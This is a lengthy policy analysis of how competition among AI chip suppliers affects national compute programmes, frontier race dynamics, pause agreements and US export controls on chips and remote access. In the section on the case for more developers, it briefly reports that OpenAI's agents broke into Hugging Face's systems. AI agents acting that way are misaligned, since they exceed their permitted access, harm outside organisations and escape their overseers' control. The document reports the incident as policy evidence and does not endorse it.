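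That comes to about $285,000 per GPU, more than twice the $126,000 implied by Bernstein's June estimate of $9.1 million for a rack of 72, which includes memory and networking. The budget may cover equipment outside the racks, or leave room for prices to rise. ZDNet Korea's *'베라루빈' 확보 속도전* (2026) reports that an earlier Korean programme of similar size paid for servers, racks, cooling, storage and networking. But in July Bae said that buying the GPUs alone would cost 3.5 trillion won, and that cooling them and linking them into a cluster would cost extra.

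The table adds a building like Pohang's, since 10,000 GPUs need somewhere to run. In the last column, the GPUs make up the same share of the equipment cost as in Bernstein's estimate, about 44%, and only they get cheaper:

| Trillion won | Planned | All equipment at half price | GPUs alone at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for 10,000 GPUs | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.01 |
| Data | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
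| Talent programme | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Building | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | **5.28** | **3.35** | **4.44** |
| Saving | none | 36% | 16% |

If all the equipment cost half as much, the 1.9 trillion won saved would pay for three such buildings, or for more than twice the planned data. If only the GPUs got cheaper, the saving would pay for one building and leave about 240 billion won.

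The government could also spend its whole equipment budget and get more GPUs. A Vera Rubin GPU has roughly the rated speed of eight H100s, so 10,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s, less than 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the GPUs start work in November 2027 and frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, a training run a tenth the size of the largest at that date would take about ten months on 10,000 GPUs. With all equipment at half price, the government could buy 20,000 GPUs and the run would take five months. If the GPUs were cheaper but the other equipment was not, it could buy about 12,800 and the run would take eight months.

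Halving the price of all the equipment would help this project a lot, because a model that took ten months to train would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. But 20,000 GPUs would need a second building, and probably more engineers to keep them working together.

Private money could matter more than the price of chips. Companies that join the project have to match the government's investment. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition politician, said the plan involved about 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private investment (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). The government hasn't settled the plan's structure, but if the private share did reach 11 trillion won, it would be more than five times what the state would save if the price of all its equipment halved.

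Even with this money, the project's immediate target is below the frontier. Nam says the government wants a model that can compete with leading Chinese open-weight models. The best of those scored 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

### When the price of chips decides

GPUs and their equipment make up 82% of South Korea's planned frontier budget. That is a much larger share than Cottier and colleagues found for accelerators, other server parts and networking in the costs of frontier developers, partly because a state can leave salaries and buildings to the companies it supports. A government often has to approve the whole purchase at once, so a lower price might lead its finance ministry to approve a programme it would otherwise reject.

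Cheaper chips could make the EU's gigafactories easier to fund. The European Commission's €20 billion fund comes to €4 billion for each of five sites, or €40,000 for each of the 100,000 chips planned per site. That is close to the price of a GB300 alone, so almost nothing would be left for memory outside the package, networking or buildings. If GPUs cost half as much, the same fund would leave about €2 billion a site for everything else. Member states and private investors would still have to add money, but considerably less.

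A poorer country would still struggle. At half price, South Korea's equipment would cost about $1.4 billion, more than India's entire five-year AI budget. The whole project, including the building, would cost about $2.5 billion instead of $3.9 billion. The price cut would therefore help only countries willing to spend an amount between those two totals, and many of them would still lack an experienced team.

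In an earlier purchase, South Korea's government had a fixed budget of 2.08 trillion won and planned to buy 15,000 B200 GPUs. When memory and storage became more expensive, it chose 9,704 newer GPUs instead, which the government says provide as much computing as about 19,000 B200s, according to OhmyNews' *'2조' 규모 AI GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정*. It got more computing than planned without any fall in prices because the chips had improved.

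A second supplier could help a country even if its chips were priced the same as Nvidia's. According to ZDNet Korea, Korean officials worried that Nvidia would serve the big technology companies first, and negotiated for early deliveries of its Vera Rubin chips. If AMD or Google had chips to spare, a country like Korea could start sooner or bargain harder with Nvidia. A new national laboratory would also have little existing code to rewrite for a different chip.

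Buying from AMD or Google makes a country less dependent on Nvidia, but it doesn't make it less dependent on the United States, since all three companies are American. For that, a government would need chips from a company in another country, such as Huawei, or from a domestic designer. Korean or Japanese chips could help most with running models, because even a few good accelerators are useful for that. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so the government would also have to find factories willing to make that many.

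## How would chip competition change the race between frontier developers?

Cheaper and more varied chips have so far brought few new companies or countries to the frontier. But they can still change the gaps between existing developers, which affect how much a developer loses if it pauses to make a model safer.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In some of those changes, a company overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

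The leading developers' scores are close. In Epoch AI's figures from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the gap between OpenAI and Meta equals less than four months of progress. Each score could be off by several points, so the order of the four is uncertain.

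Open-weight models are a little further behind. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the current rate.

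The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the cyber frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. Across all skills, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI.

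These lags are much shorter than the differences in computing would imply. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an 86th of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, closing that gap would take 33 months. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to explain the difference. Followers probably catch up mostly by using better methods and learning from the leaders' models. A change in chip supply should therefore affect their performance less than their computing.

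### Three ways competition could change the spacing

Suppose a leader and a rival each have enough money for 100 units of computing, and a follower has enough for 20. A newcomer also has enough for 20, but nobody will sell it any chips. The amount of computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, so the follower is 12 months behind. Assume budgets stay fixed and all the developers use computing equally well.

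In the first case, everyone's price halves. In the second, one developer gets in-house chips at 44% below the market price, SemiAnalysis's estimate of what Google saves with its own TPU. In the third, a new supplier sells chips to the newcomer. The table gives each developer's computing and how far it is behind the leader:

| Case | Leader | Rival | Follower | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100, level | 20, 12 months | none |
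| Half price for everyone | 200 | 200, level | 40, 12 months | none |
| In-house chips for the leader | about 180 | 100, 4 months | 20, 16 months | none |
| In-house chips for the follower | 100 | 100, level | 36, 8 months | none |
| New supply for the newcomer | 100 | 100, level | 20, 12 months | 20, 12 months |

An equal price cut changes neither the number of developers near the frontier nor the distance between them, unless it attracts new investors.

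In-house chips widen the gap between developers if their owner already leads and narrow it if the owner is behind. In 2026 they seem to have done some of both. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Google shares its TPUs with Anthropic, whose spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The chips have therefore helped keep several leaders close together, while smaller developers without such deals have probably fallen further behind in computing power.

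Only the case where the newcomer gets new supply adds a developer, and it does not change the leaders' position. If factories are full and the newcomer's 20 units come equally from the two leaders' orders, each leader has 90 and the newcomer is 11 months behind instead of 12.

Investment could matter far more than chip competition. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models close in compute to the largest training run. In the low scenario, AI progress disappoints and only one or two developers keep spending. In the high scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars, so many more developers can raise the money.

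### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

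A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

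s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ set at 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk in these examples. The risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a weak team then has a reason to gamble and a team with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

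When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on enmity, e, and on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if it values the leader's success, s × (1 − e), at least as highly as its own success at that lower safety level. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ ÷ e without being overtaken. With enmity at 1, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers that limit from 0.3 to 0.1. Extra teams affect safety in this version only because they usually narrow the gap between the best two.

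More teams can even lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In this model, in-house chips make the race safer if the leader has them, because they extend its lead, but usually make it more dangerous if a follower or newcomer does. The model assumes a single race with one winner, but in reality the lead has changed every few weeks and the developers that lost it have stayed in business. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, whereas many businesses won't buy an AI model they can't trust. Finally, it treats a team's capability as a matter of luck, so it can't be used to predict what happens when everyone can buy more computing power.

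### When cheaper computing makes developers less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of computing. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance rises. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.

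If all developers are identical, more expensive computing makes them safer only when:

θ > α ÷ β

Suppose a price cut leads a developer to double its computing for both performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, a developer that starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster ends with 77%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to 83%.

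No one has a good measurement of θ for frontier AI systems, so we can't use the model to determine whether a price war between chip suppliers would make developers safer. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew. But that research compared language models by size rather than by the amount of computing used. We also can't learn much from a chatbot's refusals about how hard it is to control a system that acts on its own.

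In the model, one developer can also get a discount on computing, much as a developer with in-house chips does. In most of the examples the favoured developer pays half price, which is close to the 44% saving on TPUs. A big enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developer can hardly compete and the favoured one can spend freely on safety. A moderate discount can do harm, because both developers still have to race. When θ is high, having no discount is safest. At somewhat lower values, it is best to favour the developer that is better at turning computing into performance.

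Jensen and colleagues find that giving a discount to a developer only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often reduces overall safety. The rivals cut corners to keep up, and the favoured developer's extra precautions may not make up for it.

All these results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not from a mathematical proof. The model doesn't let developers enter or leave, so it can't describe a newcomer that gets chips for the first time. Its only input is computing, so if safety work depends more on people than performance work does, cheaper chips will favour performance more than the formula suggests.

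### The case for more developers

In both models, rivals mainly add pressure, but they can also limit a leader's power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about concentrated power in an essay earlier in 2026, according to Quartz. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that are cleverer than Nobel laureates and work together. If only one company had such systems, customers and governments would have no other supplier.

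Having more developers would also make outside checks easier, because regulators could compare what one company says is possible with what another does. Developers that tried different methods would be less likely to share a fault, and staff who objected to a decision could leave for a competitor.

Access to a second developer's model can be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because criminals, unlike hospitals, can change tactics within a week.

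Pilz and colleagues see a different advantage in the leader having some lead. Dangerous skills will probably appear first in the leader's models, which it can then use to find and fix weaknesses before others have the same skills. AISI estimates that defenders would have four to seven months before an open-weight model could match the best closed model in cyberattacks. Extra chips for followers could shorten that time. In biology, even a long delay might not be enough, since defending against a new disease may be much harder than creating one.

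The number of developers matters most if any of them can cause a disaster, whether or not it is ahead. Suppose each has a 95% chance of avoiding one and the risks are independent. The chance that all of them avoid one is then 77% with five developers and 60% with ten. If only the winner's system is dangerous, adding developers doesn't multiply the risk in this way. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a developer's internal systems can harm outsiders before any developer has won the race.

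### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The statement says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

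Amodei set out his own plan for slowing development in September. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

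This is some evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the race models, since close competitors said publicly that they should slow down, though they gave up little by saying so. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on its own by delaying pretraining of its next flagship model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January rather than November, at least six weeks later than planned, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. Smaller research projects continued, which made up for part of the delay.

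Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index. In that time, the top score normally rises by 1.6 points and the computing used to train frontier models grows by about 20%. Anthropic therefore accepted a real but not ruinous risk of falling behind. It also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Cheaper chips would not have reduced the staff time this took.

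The formal agreements are about oversight rather than speed. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the voluntary accord they had signed with the Trump administration. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment limits how much computing a company may use or how soon it may train its next model.

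### Would more developers make an agreement harder?

A pause needs the support of every developer that could take the lead before it ends. Suppose OpenAI had stopped in spring 2026 and everyone else had continued to improve by 14 points a year. Using Epoch's scores from that time, these developers could have caught up:

| Length of pause | Points the others gain | Developers that could catch up |
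|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | None of those below |
| 3 months | 3.5 | Google, Anthropic |
| 6 months | 7 | Google, Anthropic, Meta |
| 9 months | 10.5 | The same three, plus Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai |

Progress comes in jumps and the best models may be secret, so the dates are rough. But on these numbers, a six-month pause would have needed agreement from four companies, all of them American, and a nine-month pause from at least seven, three of them Chinese.

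For a short pause, how close developers are to the frontier therefore matters more than how many there are. Fifty developers two years behind wouldn't affect a six-month agreement, although they could still cause accidents or help criminals. If chip competition brought Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai two or three months closer to the frontier, the six-month pause would need agreement from seven companies instead of four, even though no new developer had entered.

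Each additional company in an agreement makes it more likely that at least one will cheat. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 66% with four companies and 48% with seven. The real odds could be worse, because one company's cheating would give the others a reason to cheat too.

Amodei wants to solve this with legislation because "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," as he wrote, according to UA.News. A law could cover new American developers automatically, so it would matter less how many there are. It would not bind developers in China, which helps explain why the employees asked for an international effort.

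A pause could last longer than the table suggests before anyone caught up, because followers would have fewer new models to learn from.

Which developer gets the extra chips also matters. In 2026, Anthropic gained more from Nvidia's rivals than any other independent developer, and it then proposed the slowdown. If Amazon and Google had supplied the same capacity to a company that opposed a slowdown, the race would have been about as close, but an agreement would have been much harder to reach.

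## What would more chip suppliers do to export controls and other compute chokepoints?

A government that wants to slow AI development, or keep a rival country behind, needs something it can monitor and withhold. The United States has mostly chosen chips. More chip designers would give buyers more sellers, but almost all of those designers depend on the same few factories and machines. Competition between them therefore weakens American controls far less than a complete Chinese supply chain would.

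### Why governments try to control computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why computing is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and add up their rated speeds. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in chip production, which makes those steps chokepoints, where a handful of firms or states can deny access to everyone else.

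Governments can use these properties to find out who is developing advanced AI and to influence who gets to build it. Competition between chip designers mostly affects how concentrated the supply is. A data centre full of TPUs is about as easy to find as one full of Nvidia GPUs.

One criticism is that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, slightly outscored Grok 4 with far less of it. A fixed compute limit also weakens each year as developers learn to do more with each operation.

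Control over chips is also of little use once a developer has released a model's parameters, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A specialised model, for example in biology, could be dangerous without needing a large cluster. Finally, whoever can withhold chips may use that power to protect favoured companies rather than the public. These are good reasons not to rely on chip controls alone, but the leading developers still use far more computing power than anyone else.

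### The supply chain, stage by stage

A buyer gets chips only if a company at every stage of production agrees to help make them. A government that controls one stage can therefore block a buyer even if many companies compete at the others, unless the buyer finds a way around the restriction.

| Stage | Main companies | Effect of more chip designers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Almost none |
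| Processor manufacturing | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Small, unless new orders help Samsung and Intel grow |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Small, though some new chips don't need it |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, then Intel, ASE, Amkor and others | More packaging companies to supervise |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | More sellers for a refused buyer to try |
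| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies | More places to rent, if designers sell to independent clouds |

ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. The United States can restrict their exports through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, extended this rule to more chipmaking machines and tightened controls on memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the extended rule covers a foreign machine if it contains a single American chip, and exporters must presume that every machine does.

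Foundries, which make processors for other companies, have to check who their customers are. After TSMC unknowingly made dies for Huawei, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. In April, BIS (2026) described three ways to rebut that presumption, which depend on official approval of the packaging company, official approval of the chip's designer, or the designer meeting set criteria.

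BIS tightened these checks again in November 2026. If the designer comes from China or certain other countries, the foundry can generally no longer rely on its own evidence about the chip, and the designer itself must be "approved" or "authorised", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says Israeli designers can't become "authorised", so any without existing approval face immediate disruption. A new chip designer therefore has to satisfy the American government before a factory can deliver its advanced chips. More designers mean more companies to vet and more chances for a front company to evade the checks, but the vetting still happens at a few factories.

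Control is looser at the design stage because one company's caution matters less when buyers can go to another seller. In 2026, Nvidia told customers that it wouldn't sell to anyone who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A data-centre owner who rejects that condition could try AMD, or perhaps Google. Only a law or regulation can impose the same condition on every seller.

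For now, the chip shortage makes controls easier for sellers to accept. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia expects no effect because it has so many other orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Once supply catches up with demand, sellers will lose revenue whenever they refuse a customer, and a competitor may take the order. Sellers will then have more reason to look for loopholes and to lobby against new rules.

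A Chinese supply chain would bypass American control at every stage except chipmaking equipment, where SMIC still struggles without ASML's best machines. BIS has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning may deter a bank with an office in New York, but probably not a state-owned company in a country already under sanctions. Huawei's small output also leaves it few chips to export.

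### Licences to sell chips to China

BIS defines its limits by performance, so they apply to AMD and Google as well as Nvidia. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell some of these chips to China. BIS had normally refused such licences, but it began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, though the MI325X only just qualifies, with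 a TPP of about 20,900.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers from the shortage. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need. For any product, it can ship China and Macau at most half the number of units it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Other conditions require an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment and the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

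Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The rule remained in force, so AMD could still apply to sell the MI325X.

By then, China's own restrictions mattered as much as America's. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Those chips had about as much computing power as SpaceXAI did at the end of 2025.

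Congress may soon have a say in these sales. The AI Overwatch Act would require exporters to get a licence for chips above a set performance level, and would ban sales of chips above a higher level to China and other "countries of concern". It would also let Congress block individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

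### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing time was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy with a rule it published on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must presume it is over the limit.

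For each chip, the number that a data centre can provide to these companies without a licence is 12 million divided by its TPP:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Could its maker apply to sell it to China under the January rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | about 760 | Yes, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | about 570 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,400 | about 1,150 | In theory, but Amazon's quota would be close to zero |
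| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | about 325 | No, it is too fast |

Trainium2 is slow enough to qualify for sale to China, but Amazon mostly keeps it in its own data centres. Amazon has shipped few to American customers, so capping exports at half that number would allow almost no sales to China.

Under Nvidia's own policy, the owner of 100,000 GPUs could rent 50,000 of them to Chinese companies. The new rule allows fewer than a thousand H200s without a licence, which is still enough to train a modest model. At the 40% efficiency assumed for earlier estimates, 760 H200s would match the computing used to pretrain Huawei's openPangu-2.0-Pro in a little under five months.

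The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that work as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent a few hundred chips at each of fifty sites. It couldn't use those chips for a large pretraining run, but it could use them to serve customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. If chip competition creates more independent cloud companies, it will be easier to find fifty sites.

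According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a US licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. Google and Amazon get no general exemption for their foreign data centres, but Google could install TPUs in its own Singapore data centre without this licence. It would need one to sell the same TPUs to a Singaporean cloud company. This favours American hyperscalers over the independent clouds that a newcomer might prefer to rent from.

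The rule controls exports, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company that rented Trainium2 chips in Indiana would probably fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't do so before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

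Without that law, the November rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now claims it had already banned some of these rentals in 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim as a surprise to companies that thought they were obeying the law.

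### Checking where chips are

Licences only work if a chip stays where the exporter said it would go. In March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, a House committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill would make Nvidia, AMD and other American companies check that their chips haven't ended up in China, but wouldn't require tracking technology or a remote off switch.

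The strictest option in the bill is a location check by signal, or ping. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can't speed up an answer, so a fast one shows that the chip is nearby, though a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The method also fails if someone can copy the key out of the chip.

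The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this and put nothing in writing.

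The Commerce Department could choose a weaker option, such as periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that smugglers can prepare if they know when inspectors are coming. Random visits would clearly be better. Rehman also objects that the department would have a year to impose any requirement at all.

With more suppliers, each would need its own secure keys and software, and smugglers would look for the supplier with the weakest security. Smuggling risk also varies by chip. AMD's GPUs, like Nvidia's, work in ordinary servers that anyone can resell. Google and Amazon know where most of their chips are because they operate them. A stolen Google TPU is also worth less, since few companies have software for it. These protections will weaken if Google sells many more TPUs and the software becomes easier to use.

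### A few clouds or many sites

Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power. This makes oversight fairly simple, because a cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It also lets those companies, and any government that can put pressure on them, cut off a developer quickly. They could use that power against a reckless laboratory, but also against a competitor or a foreign country that has fallen out with Washington.

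If many vendors sold chips to many sites, no single owner would have that power. An overseer would have to deal with far more owners, some in countries that don't cooperate. How much that matters depends on what the overseer is looking for.

Training a model near the frontier in late 2026 would take about 40,000 H100s for four months, based on the earlier estimate for a newcomer. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for at most 500 clusters of that size. A register of 500 sites is manageable whether 5 companies own them or 300, although developers may get better at spreading one run over several sites. But the same chips could also form more than 26,000 groups of 750, roughly the size that triggers the remote-access rule, and nobody could inspect all of those regularly.

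Selling chips more widely would therefore make it harder to control who uses AI or adapts an open-weight model, but it would have a much smaller effect on governments' ability to find frontier pretraining. A government that cares mainly about pretraining could let ownership spread and require only the largest sites to report. The monthly reports in the November rule could be a model for handling a mix of chips. Suppliers must list the product, its TPP and the quantity, so officials can add up TPUs and GPUs in one unit.

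### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

People who think the controls work can point to Chinese developers' behaviour. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs after failing to train on Ascend, and other companies rented American chips abroad. When BIS restricted those rentals, Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

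The same article describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the method is sound, outsiders may also be able to use it to test claims that a model was trained on Chinese chips. The finding suggests that some Chinese developers are getting around the export controls, and that some of China's best models are weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are.

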